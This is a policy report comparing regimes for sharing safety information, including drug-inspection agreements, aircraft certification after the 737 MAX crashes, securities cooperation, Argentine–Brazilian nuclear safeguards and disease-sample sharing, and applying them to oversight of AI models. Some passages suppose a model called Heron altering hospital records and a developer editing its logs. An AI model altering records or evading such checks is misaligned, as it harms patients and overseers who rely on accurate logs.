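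**Data localisation.** Some members require companies to store certain data inside the country, as Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law did for some user data. In June, before DEFA's text was public, the trade association techUK expected the agreement to ban only "unnecessary" localisation, according to a note carried by Wired-Gov. Under such a ban, governments could keep any rules they considered necessary.

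These rules don't necessarily stop regulators from warning other countries, since a duty to store data locally doesn't always forbid sending a copy abroad, and regulators can remove the patients' names. But the rules can make incidents harder to find. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own old records. If logs from ten countries are stored in ten places under different access rules, a developer will find it harder to notice that the same thing has happened in three of those countries.

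Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the global network NAAIMES. It can share the network's published methods and already offers its Moonshot platform for testing, but it cannot share confidential results without the supplier's consent. Its work with the network also cannot replace tests across the region, because the network's exercise in ten languages left out Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Filipino.

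Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027, as DEFA takes effect. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore's plans for the year include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders, mainly for companies. Singapore would also be well placed to connect the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur with its own institute.

### A treaty that took nine years

African governments chose a binding text at an earlier stage, when the African Union adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. The Malabo Convention needed 15 ratifications and came into force only on 8 June 2023, almost nine years later. Several of the continent's largest digital economies, including Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya, were not among the first 15 states to ratify.

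The convention covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. It restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the African Union that do not protect it adequately, and it encourages members to set up bodies that exchange information about cyber threats. It was not written with AI models in mind, so it contains no duty to report a dangerous capability or share a test result.

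At the same pace, an AI treaty that the African Union adopted at the end of 2026 would come into force in late 2035. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months between closed models and freely available ones. Even at seven months, freely available models could catch up with today's closed models, and then with their successors, 15 times before the treaty took effect. A limit that named particular capabilities would be useless by then.

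African Union members can ratify treaties faster than they ratified the Malabo Convention. Their free trade agreement needed 22 ratifications, seven more than the convention, but came into force in May 2019, only 14 months after it opened for signature. Trade ministries expected to gain from joining early. The Malabo Convention mostly required governments to write new laws and set up new authorities, and a country that delayed lost little. A treaty on AI warnings might attract ratifications more quickly if countries had to join before receiving other members' alerts.

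The slow case is also a guide to what belongs in a treaty. Duties such as naming a contact, warning an affected country and protecting confidential files belong there because they will not become obsolete while awaiting ratification. Test methods and risk thresholds belong in an annex that officials can amend. Governments that are ready could apply the duties provisionally while others finish their domestic procedures, much as DEFA lets some members start early.

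The African Union has worked through policy documents. Its 2022 Data Policy Framework encourages members to make their data laws compatible so that data can move between them. Its Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, covers 2025 to 2030 and calls for national strategies, skills and safeguards. Officials can produce such documents much faster than treaties. But neither document is binding, so neither gives an official legal authority to send a developer's confidential file to another country.

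Kenya, the only African member of NAAIMES, could link the rest of the continent to the global network. The network's language exercise found weak safeguards in Kiswahili, which should concern Tanzania and Uganda as much as Kenya. But no public arrangement appears to require Kenya to pass such findings on through the African Union, or to fund it to do so.

### Regional networks or one more layer?

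The Atlantic Council makes the fullest case for regional networks. It proposes a federated system in which regional bodies build expertise on local conditions and contribute to shared international baselines, and cites the Smart Africa AI Council as an early example. It models this system on the internet, which relies on common standards and many independent institutions instead of a central authority. Knowledge would flow in both directions, and countries that mostly use AI would have some say over the tests.

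The comparison with the internet is weak because a computer can check immediately whether another computer follows the same protocol, but a regulator cannot easily check whether a foreign institute has judged a model's answers fairly. Federation spreads test methods well, but it does not by itself give regulators in Bangkok a reason to trust a verdict from an institute in Penang.

Languages and politics provide stronger arguments for regional networks. No global network will test every model in Khmer or Hausa, while a regional one could share the cost among the countries that need it. Regional groups can also work with governments outside NAAIMES. Japan helps ASEAN with AI testing, and in November Malaysia called for closer cooperation with China on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*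 (2026). China, which is not a NAAIMES member, develops some of the world's most capable models.

Southeast Asia cannot count on the superpowers to warn it, either. *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (Phar and Li, 2026) argues that the US–China channel will manage crises between the two governments but will not protect the region from the side effects of frontier technology. If ASEAN's 11 countries, with some 680 million people, jointly requested prompt incident reports, a developer would find the request harder to put off than Singapore's in October.

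The main objection is the staff time required. Besides the new network, ASEAN already has the working group, a guide to AI governance with a supplement on generative AI, a roadmap for responsible AI and a safety-testing programme. In smaller countries, the same few officials probably attend to all of them. Yet Indonesia still urged its neighbours in June to develop a shared governance framework, as Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026) reports. The Atlantic Council itself warns against creating another collection of disconnected institutions.

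Duplication would do the most damage in test methods. If Southeast Asia, Africa and NAAIMES each wrote their own rules for scoring a model, nobody could compare the results, and each would need its own experts to maintain its rules. A regional secretariat also wouldn't secure access to unreleased models, because developers and the American government control that access.

Regional networks are therefore worth their cost if they use NAAIMES's methods and spend their money on work it does not do, namely adapting tests to local languages, collecting reports of incidents from local use and keeping a list of contacts. ASEAN could start with the contact list because the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that includes the United States and China, already has a directory of contacts for cyber incidents. Each government could add an official who handles AI.

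## What happened when medicines, aviation and finance regulators relied on one another?

A government with a good contact list still does not know whether to believe the answers it gets. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and securities markets have faced this problem with their foreign counterparts for decades. American and European drug regulators took 21 years to accept each other's factory inspections in full. Aviation authorities had long accepted one another's approvals when two crashes of the same new aircraft model killed 346 people. Securities regulators exchange thousands of requests for confidential information a year, but they had to write an extra agreement in 2019 to comply with European privacy law.

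### Why the 1998 medicines agreement failed

American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same drug factory in the same year, even when the factory had a strong record. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to stop this duplication by accepting each other's inspection reports on good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines cleanly and consistently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, had three years from 1 December 1998 to decide whether the inspectorates of the 15 member states were equivalent to its own.

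In *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the FDA's progress. The agreement listed about 30 criteria, but FDA officials had not worked out how to apply them or which features of their own system a foreign system had to share. They expected the work to cost about $10 million, including the first year of operation.

The legal standard was not especially strict. Under the 1998 *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, two systems were equivalent if they were "sufficiently comparable", even if their procedures differed. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) attributes the failure mainly to confidentiality and to the FDA's doubts about national inspectorates, doubts that became critical when ten more countries joined the EU in 2004. The FDA had to black out trade secrets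 in the reports it sent to Europe, while most EU countries could send complete reports. According to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, FDA staff later compared complete and redacted reports and concluded that a foreign regulator could not identify trends from the redacted ones.

### Watching the auditors

A 2012 American law allowed the FDA to rely on foreign inspectorates that it judged capable of meeting American requirements. The law also allowed the agency to share trade secrets from inspections with a foreign government, provided that it first certified the government's "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them and obtained a written promise of confidentiality.

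In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe the audits in which European inspectorates check one another. Pharmacy Times reports that in the first, British and Norwegian auditors examined Sweden's inspectorate. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, lists the dates of the eight audits the FDA had observed by the end of 2015. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains that the auditors used 78 indicators and watched national inspectors at work in a factory. American observers could therefore judge both the inspectors and the auditors, including whether one European authority would criticise another.

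The FDA then assessed each authority itself. It read conflict-of-interest rules, sample inspection reports and training records, and checked whether the authority had a full list of its drug factories. The EU examined the FDA in the same way, visiting three district offices, its main campus and a laboratory in 2015.

The United States and the European Union signed a revised agreement in March 2017. USTR's *Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* calls the European assessment one of "equivalence" and the American one of "capability". The FDA recognised each European inspectorate when it was ready, and EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists the dates. EMA no longer lists the United Kingdom, one of the eight countries in the first group, because the country has left the EU.

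| Period | Inspectorates recognised for human medicines | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 8 |
| March to November 2018 | Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania | 20 |
| February to April 2019 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Poland, Slovenia | 24 |
| June and July 2019 | Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Slovakia | 28 |

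The FDA recognised Sweden and Greece about three years after their observed audits, and Germany about four years after its audit. The EU wanted all its members included, so the agreement would have lapsed if the FDA had not finished by 15 July 2019. The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last member, four days before the deadline. Such a deadline stops a partner from choosing only the countries it likes, but it may also tempt assessors to pass the last few.

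Under this agreement the regulators exchange full inspection reports. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) compares 11 recognition agreements and finds that the other ten rely mainly on certificates, with reports available on request. FDA officials told GAO they wanted the report because a factory with a valid foreign certificate could still break American law. American rules require separate facilities for making penicillin, and some other countries have no such rule.

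The regulators do not have to draw the same conclusion from a report or punish a company in the same way. Each may still inspect any factory itself, but expects to do so only in exceptional cases. If their inspectors disagree about a factory, the regulators discuss why.

### What the medicines agreement saved

Abdoo (2019) reported for the FDA in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* that by December 2019 the agency had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European authorities had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for them. A foreign inspection cost the FDA about $41,000 to $44,000 in fiscal 2007, according to GAO. At those prices the 157 inspections would have cost $6.4 million to $6.9 million, less than the FDA had expected to spend on assessing 15 countries in 1999. The agreement had therefore probably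 not yet paid for itself. But the FDA still receives European reports every year, and The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports a record 198 inspections by partner authorities in fiscal 2024.

Officials cared more about where inspectors went than about the money. Corrigan explained in *Remarks of Dara Corrigan* (2017) that the FDA made 43% of its foreign inspections in the EU from 2011 to 2015. Only 5% of its EU inspections found serious problems, the same rate as in the United States, compared with 14% in India and 22% in China. Corrigan estimated that if the FDA had relied on the EU's inspectorates in 2016, it could have almost doubled its inspections in India and China.

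The actual shift was smaller. The share of Indian sites the FDA inspected rose from 23% in 2016 to 34% in fiscal 2024, and the share of Chinese sites rose from 21% to 28%, although the counts for the two years may not cover the same kinds of site. The FDA was short of experienced investigators by then, so the agreement's effect is hard to isolate. RAPS reports that the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019 because of the agreement. But *More FDA Inspections again*, a trade news item, reports that American inspections in the EU rose again in 2023, and that about three quarters were of a kind the agreement should cover. Some of them may have been catch-up inspections after the pandemic.

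None of these figures measures whether medicines became safer. The National Academies committee found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work. Schwartz (2016), in *FDA's Mutual Reliance Initiative*, had objected beforehand that the FDA's own inspections were inconsistent and that the agency had no objective measure of drug quality. If so, the FDA could not have known whether foreign inspectors missed more faults than its own. The objection is sound, but it also weakens the case for repeating every inspection, since a second inconsistent inspection would add little useful information.

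The agreement still excludes human vaccines, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary inspectorates only in May 2026. Reliance can also fail when all regulators need it at once. During the pandemic, regulators had fewer foreign reports to use because they had all reduced or stopped their inspections abroad. Partners' reports still helped the FDA assess some sites that its own staff could not reach, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2021.

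### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

A country that buys aircraft rarely tests the design from scratch. The authority in the maker's home country issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules, and other authorities validate it after limited checks of their own. They receive design data and the home authority's findings, and later its orders to repair faults. The United States and the EU have had an agreement to work this way since 2011. Their trust in each other rested on similar rules and decades of joint work.

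The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. After a false reading, it contributed to the crash of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, which killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

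The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Other authorities that validated the aircraft had therefore relied on a judgement that the FAA did not know enough to make.

Foreign authorities that let the aircraft keep flying after the Lion Air crash also do not seem to have seen an FAA analysis from late 2018. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A committee of the US Congress published the estimate a year later.

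After the second crash they stopped waiting for the FAA:

- **11 March 2019.** China became the first major authority to ground the aircraft, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told foreign authorities that the 737 MAX was still airworthy.
- **12 March.** Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA suspended flights.
- **13 March.** Canada acted after seeing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later, citing the same kind of data and evidence from the crash site.

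The other authorities acted before they could prove a common cause, and they were right. They could do so because they still had the power to keep an aircraft out of their airspace after validating its foreign certificate.

Europe then did much of the work it would normally have left to the Americans. EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes without delegating any of the work to the FAA. It reviewed the wider flight control system as well as MCAS, assessed the new pilot training and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later with extra conditions. It allowed pilots to disable a false stall warning that might distract them, and temporarily barred them from flying certain high-precision approaches. China approved the aircraft only in December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger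 flights on the aircraft until January 2023.

Regulators continued to rely on one another, but less than before. EASA still accepts most American findings, but Patrick Ky, then its director, announced that it would review American designs more independently. EASA had the engineers to do this partly because it also certifies Airbus aircraft. Most countries have nobody who could review a flight control system, so they waited and then followed the FAA, EASA or both.

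### How securities regulators screen new members

Securities regulators mostly exchange evidence for investigations. If someone in Milan uses an account in Singapore to trade illegally before a takeover, the Italian regulator needs the account owner's name. In May 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) opened a multilateral memorandum for such requests. About 130 authorities have signed it. Without it, they would have needed almost 8,400 separate agreements to connect every pair.

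A regulator can't join just by promising to cooperate. It has to answer detailed questions about its laws, and other members check the answers. It must be able to:

- obtain bank and brokerage records, and identify who really owns or controls an account;
- take statements from people involved, or at least ask for them;
- pass the material abroad, whatever domestic secrecy laws provide;
- help even if the conduct under investigation would be legal at home;
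- keep foreign requests confidential and use the material only for permitted purposes.

Many regulators lacked some of these powers when they applied. IOSCO put them on a separate list while they sought new laws, and later published the names of members that had still not qualified. This gave finance ministries a reason, independent of any particular case, to change the law. In 2016 IOSCO added an enhanced memorandum for regulators with further powers, such as the power to obtain auditors' working papers and telephone records. Members without those powers can stay in the original memorandum.

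Signatories made 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s. The increase shows that regulators find the system useful, but the figures don't measure how quickly or fully they answer requests. A signatory may refuse a request on public interest grounds.

The EU's GDPR created a problem for securities regulators in May 2018, because the files they exchange are full of personal data. IOSCO's 2002 memorandum, which governs these exchanges, is not legally binding and did not give the people named in the files the rights that the GDPR requires. IOSCO and the EU's securities authority therefore drafted an administrative arrangement, on which the European Data Protection Board gave a favourable opinion in February 2019. Authorities inside and outside Europe sign it and promise to limit further transfers, let people request access to their data or corrections, and offer some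 form of redress. A European regulator can suspend transfers to an authority that breaks these promises. The memorandum did not change, so regulators outside Europe did not have to renegotiate their dealings with one another.

### What AI safety institutes could copy

AI safety institutes could start with observed audits, which produce evidence that documents cannot. However, the FDA could watch Europeans audit one another, as British and Norwegian auditors did in Sweden, only because they already did so, and the institutes have no such practice to observe. NAAIMES would first have to agree on its own list of indicators, such as whether an institute keeps complete logs or lets staff with shares in a developer test its models. Canada and Japan could then audit the British institute while South Korea watched. A sceptical buying country could also observe, even if it lacked the expertise to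 lead an audit.

An entry test like IOSCO's would take little more than officials' time, since most of the relevant laws are public. It would check whether an institute can obtain a developer's logs, pass them to a foreign authority and protect what it receives from disclosure. Hardly any member would pass today. The British institute would fail on obtaining logs, and the EU's AI Office would fail on passing them abroad. A strict test would still give governments a list of laws to change, and an institute without the necessary powers could join alongside a regulator that has them.

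The 2012 American law is a model for the confidentiality arrangement that the AI Office lacks. The European Commission could certify that a partner government can protect trade secrets and has done so in practice, then obtain its written commitment to keep them confidential. The FDA did this with every EU country, which shows that the process is possible, though slow.

Three or four institutes could begin by accepting one another's reports on a single kind of test. Automated capability tests of released models are the obvious choice because the network's July guidance already covers them. Tests of agents and safeguards could wait, as vaccines have in medicines regulation. A deadline for assessing all willing members would prevent the first few from excluding the rest.

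The institutes should exchange full reports because countries set different limits for AI models, as they have different rules for making penicillin. A country that accepts another's report should still be free to act alone. If Heron altered records in one hospital, the buying country could suspend it at once, as aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX, and review the foreign institute's evidence afterwards.

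### Where the comparison breaks down

An inspection report on a factory remains useful for years because factories change slowly, but AI developers can update a model weekly. A three-year assessment is still reasonable for an institute, because its independence and record-keeping can outlast many models. But a government should accept a report on Heron only for the version tested, and only until the developer changes it significantly. Recognition of the institute should also cover only specific kinds of test, as laboratory accreditation does.

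The medicines agreement also suited the United States and the EU because both made drugs. In fiscal 2019 the FDA's catalogue had 1,793 manufacturing sites in the United States and 858 in the EU, so each side could save the other a lot of travel for inspections. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China. The American institute would therefore save little work by accepting tests from Japan or Kenya in return for their accepting its own.

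Aviation is closer to AI in this respect, since a few countries build the large aircraft and the rest depend on those countries' regulators. After the 737 MAX, Europe could check American work partly because it had an aircraft industry and a regulator of similar standing to the American one. The EU's AI Office, by comparison, has only a small evaluation unit. Very few other governments could repeat a full evaluation of a frontier model, and those that could would need the developer's cooperation to test it before release.

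Inspectors and accident investigators have advantages that AI institutes lack. Drug inspectors can enter a factory by law, whereas an observer watching the British institute's work would see only what the developer had chosen to allow. The Ethiopian crash was public knowledge within hours, and a satellite company held tracking data that Boeing did not control. Australia, by contrast, learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI reported it. Authorities could ground every 737 MAX in their airspace, but no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

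Countries without developers can offer sales in exchange, because their hospitals and ministries buy these models. Several of these countries could require the same full test report before buying a model, and accept the report from any institute that had passed the audits. Developers that wanted the sales would have to agree to share the report.

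## How have states shared sensitive material despite distrust?

In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each suspected the other of secretly preparing to build a nuclear bomb, a more serious suspicion than American and European drug regulators' doubts about each other's thoroughness. Yet the two countries now inspect each other's nuclear plants. The United States, the Soviet Union and China were also rivals, and within five months of the Chernobyl disaster they agreed to warn other countries about nuclear accidents, but their agreement included no inspections. Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly flu virus abroad in 2007, and governments are still negotiating over what countries should get in return for such samples.

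### Two neighbours and their secret plants

In 1983 neither Argentina nor Brazil had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Both could in theory have built nuclear devices without breaking an international commitment, according to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*. That November Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in a plant closed to international inspectors. Enriched uranium fuels reactors and, at high enough concentrations, bombs. Some Brazilian officers wanted the option of a weapon, and Argentina could not be sure at the time how much influence they had. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that they never dominated, and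 that the navy, which won the struggle over the nuclear programme, argued against weapons.

The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* uses documents from the Argentine and Brazilian governments to trace what followed. In May 1985 Argentine diplomats proposed mutual safeguards, checks that neither country was diverting nuclear material to weapons. That September Argentina's ambassador asked to see Brazil's foreign minister because the press had reported that the army minister favoured developing a bomb. On 10 October a Brazilian air force plane left its route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. When presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil first met, at Foz do Iguaçu in November, Argentina proposed mutual safeguards again. Brazil agreed only to a joint working group.

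In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, and reported that they were for a nuclear test. Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to see the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. Two months later, Sarney sent an ambassador to Buenos Aires with a letter telling Alfonsín that Brazil could also enrich uranium, before Brazil announced it publicly. Alfonsín visited Brazil's pilot enrichment plant at Aramar in April 1988. In November the presidents toured Argentine facilities at Ezeiza for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Scientists and technicians from the two countries also began to visit each other's installations, according to Americas Quarterly (2015).

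*The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales, 1995) notes that technical advisers accompanied the presidents on guided tours of nuclear plants. A president couldn't measure uranium on such a tour, but the advisers could at least compare a plant's size and equipment with what their hosts had told them.

Both presidents had left office by 1990, and their successors went further. Fernando Collor of Brazil sealed one of the Cachimbo shafts in September 1990. In November he and Argentina's Carlos Menem announced a common accounting system for all nuclear material in the two countries. Their treaty of 18 July 1991 banned nuclear weapons as well as "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors started work in 1992.

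### How the accounting works

Each plant keeps records of its nuclear material and reports them through its national authority to ABACC. Inspectors then check the records against what is actually there, using a simple balance:

MUF = B + R − S − E

where:

- B is the amount at the start of the period;
- R is what the plant received or produced;
- S is what it shipped or used up;
- E is the amount that inspectors find at the end.

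MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 350 kg. It should have 1,050 kg left, but inspectors find 1,047 kg, so the MUF is 3 kg. Somebody may have stolen it, or the scales may be slightly off. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 kg or more in either direction about 13% of the time.

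Inspectors who raised the alarm at a gap of 3 kg would therefore make many false accusations. If they waited for a gap of 6 kg, they would make very few, but this check would miss a 3 kg theft about 93% of the time. That can be acceptable because a bomb takes more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) benchmark is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Nuclear inspectors can estimate their miss rate and decide whether it is low enough, which AI evaluators cannot yet do.

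The balance doesn't show what happened between visits, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 1,265 seals, 47 of the agency's own cameras and 1,581 measurements with portable instruments. Inspectors also visit plants to confirm that the layout matches the declared design, since an undeclared pipe could carry material that is never weighed. In 2024 they carried out 61 of these visits and 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced. For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections and 75 facilities under safeguards.

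Argentina and Brazil have equal roles in staffing ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. Each country names two of the four members of its governing commission and supplies six of the 12 officers of its secretariat, and the top two posts alternate between the countries every year. The inspectors are on call and have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, so they know how nuclear facilities work.

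A country buying an AI model would doubt a foreign institute's approval of a developer from the institute's own country, because the institute might favour it. Having two countries inspect each other largely removes this problem. A Brazilian engineer, for example, has little reason to overlook missing uranium in Argentina. But mutual inspection doesn't protect other countries if the two governments decide to cheat together.

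### Why the IAEA joined

Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, concedes that a two-country agency could carry out superficial inspections or even help hide collusion against a third country. By 1990, Argentina and Brazil had realised that the rest of the world would not accept either government's assurances about itself or the other. In December 1991 they signed a four-party agreement in Vienna with the IAEA and ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. It took effect on 4 March 1994 (IAEA, *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1994).

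The IAEA and ABACC now inspect plants together and share some equipment, but each draws its own conclusions. Argentina and Brazil accepted obligations virtually identical to those in the NPT, which both had rejected for 25 years as unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Argentina joined the NPT itself in 1995. Brazil, which had found it easier to accept these obligations under a separate agreement, joined in 1998.

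International inspection also created a conflict over industrial secrets. In 2004 Brazil put up panels to hide the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant in Resende from IAEA inspectors. Under a compromise later that year, the panels still hid the machines, but inspectors could see the pipes and valves around them, which was enough to check the flow of uranium. An AI evaluator can similarly test a model and read its logs without seeing the weights or learning how the developer trained it.

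### Which came first, trust or inspection?

The first nuclear inspections in Argentina and Brazil came about six years after their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, first met. Carasales notes that until 1989 no document the two countries signed contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding", though "confidence" appeared repeatedly. ABACC, their joint inspection agency, also traces its creation to a trust-building process that began with a cooperation agreement in 1980. The Wilson Center's oral history, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, says that Sarney and Alfonsín "took a leap of faith by deciding to trust one another".

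Argentina and Brazil did not need much trust to begin sharing nuclear secrets. Argentina proposed mutual inspections in 1985 because it was worried about Brazil, and Brazil refused while relations were still uneasy. The two countries then showed each other work they had kept secret, one step at a time, and either could have stopped if the other had not responded. This gave them information as well as goodwill. After several years of this openness, both accepted inspections, which made the trust last. Carasales argues that visits alone produce only temporary trust, because a country also needs to know what its neighbour will do in future.

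It also helped that Argentina and Brazil had settled a long dispute over the Paraná River in 1979, that civilians had replaced military rulers, and that neither country could easily afford a nuclear race. The United States restricted nuclear exports to both, though Carasales doubts that this was decisive. The two countries were competitors rather than enemies, and had not fought a war since the 1820s. Carasales therefore warns against expecting the same method to work between countries whose other relations are hostile, such as India and Pakistan.

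Governments that distrust each other's AI programmes could easily copy the first steps that Brazil and Argentina took. American and Chinese officials, who have agreed in principle on a channel for AI incidents, could invite each other's engineers to watch a test of a released model. Each government could also tell the other about an incident before announcing it, as Sarney did with Brazil's uranium enrichment. Mixed inspection teams might follow after some years, although engineers from a competing AI industry could learn much more from briefly seeing a training method than ABACC's inspectors learn from a sealed drum.

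### An account book for software

The accounting itself doesn't transfer to AI models. Stealing 10 kg of uranium leaves a plant 10 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the developer's files intact, so the accounts show no loss. Even a perfect count of every file on the developer's servers would not reveal a copy elsewhere. A bomb-maker may also need many small thefts to get enough uranium, whereas one copy of the weights is enough to run the model.

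Governments can still count the advanced chips that developers need to train and run large models, and seals and cameras work on chips as they do on fuel. Developers could protect records in a similar way by computing a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs and giving it to the other government. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the logs would produce a different one. If Heron altered hospital records months later, investigators could check whether the developer had edited its logs in the meantime, but not whether it had left something out of them originally.

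### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Argentina and Brazil signed a protocol to inform each other immediately of nuclear accidents before there was a worldwide treaty on the subject. That treaty followed the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Swedish diplomats began to ask questions. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it took effect a month later.

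Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in less than four weeks in the summer of 1986, partly because they could build on voluntary guidelines for reporting such accidents that the IAEA had published in January 1985. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, compared with 15 for the African Union's Malabo Convention.

The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The state must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA itself. It must then supply whatever it has of the following:

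- the time, exact location and nature of the accident, and the facility involved;
- the known or suspected cause, and how the accident may develop;
- the amount, composition and height of the release;
- the weather and water conditions that could carry it;
- monitoring results, and protective measures outside the site.

Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state that reports an accident must update its information as the situation changes and answer other countries' questions promptly. Parties also name contact points that must be available at all times, which is more than Australia's tip-off mailbox offered. The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. The convention does not provide for inspectors or penalties.

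Few accidents have clearly met the convention's threshold, so it is hard to say how well states have followed it. Japan was in contact with the IAEA from the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, though other governments complained about the quality of the information. In April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea protested that it had received no proper warning.

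In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Scientists used wind patterns and the measurements to trace the cloud to the southern Urals, and a large study in 2019 concluded that Russia's Mayak reprocessing complex was the probable source. Russia denied it. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so even if Mayak was responsible, Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone. Letting the state that caused an accident judge how serious it is creates a loophole that an AI treaty could easily repeat.

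The ruthenium case also shows that states had some reason to be honest, because they knew their neighbours could detect a large release. AI incidents produce no cloud that other countries can measure. Sweden discovered Chernobyl within two days with its own instruments, whereas Australia had to rely on OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare breach. A notification treaty for AI would also need governments to improve their own monitoring, for example by keeping detailed network logs and comparing suspicious traffic.

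An agreement on AI warnings would also have to settle who must send them. A reactor stays in one country, but an AI agent's developer, its operator and the servers it runs on may be in three different ones. The simplest rule would require the developer's home government to send the warning and let the other governments send one too. That rule may produce no warning if the agent runs on a modified open-weight model with no known operator.

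Negotiators can write the text before a disaster. The non-binding Paris Declaration came about four months after the Hugging Face breach, a similar pace to the response to Chernobyl in 1986, but the breach killed nobody and put much less pressure on governments. If a worse incident changed their minds, a draft that already settled the threshold, contents and contacts for warnings would let them act quickly.

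### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

States can exchange warnings without much bargaining because the sender gives up little. Disease samples are harder to share because companies can turn one country's samples into products that the country can't afford. For decades, laboratories had sent flu viruses to a World Health Organization (WHO) network that tracked how the viruses changed and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers.

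Indonesia was among the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, which killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In early 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sharing samples after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Wealthy countries had already reserved much of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccines, so Indonesia would have been among the last to get a vaccine made from its own patients' virus. The refusal made it harder for scientists everywhere, including in Indonesia, to see whether H5N1 was becoming more contagious, but it also led other governments to negotiate.

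WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The framework is not a treaty, but it relies on two standard contracts that are binding. One covers the laboratories in WHO's network. The other covers companies and other outsiders that receive samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential. Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as:

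- donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine output to WHO as they produce it;
- reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

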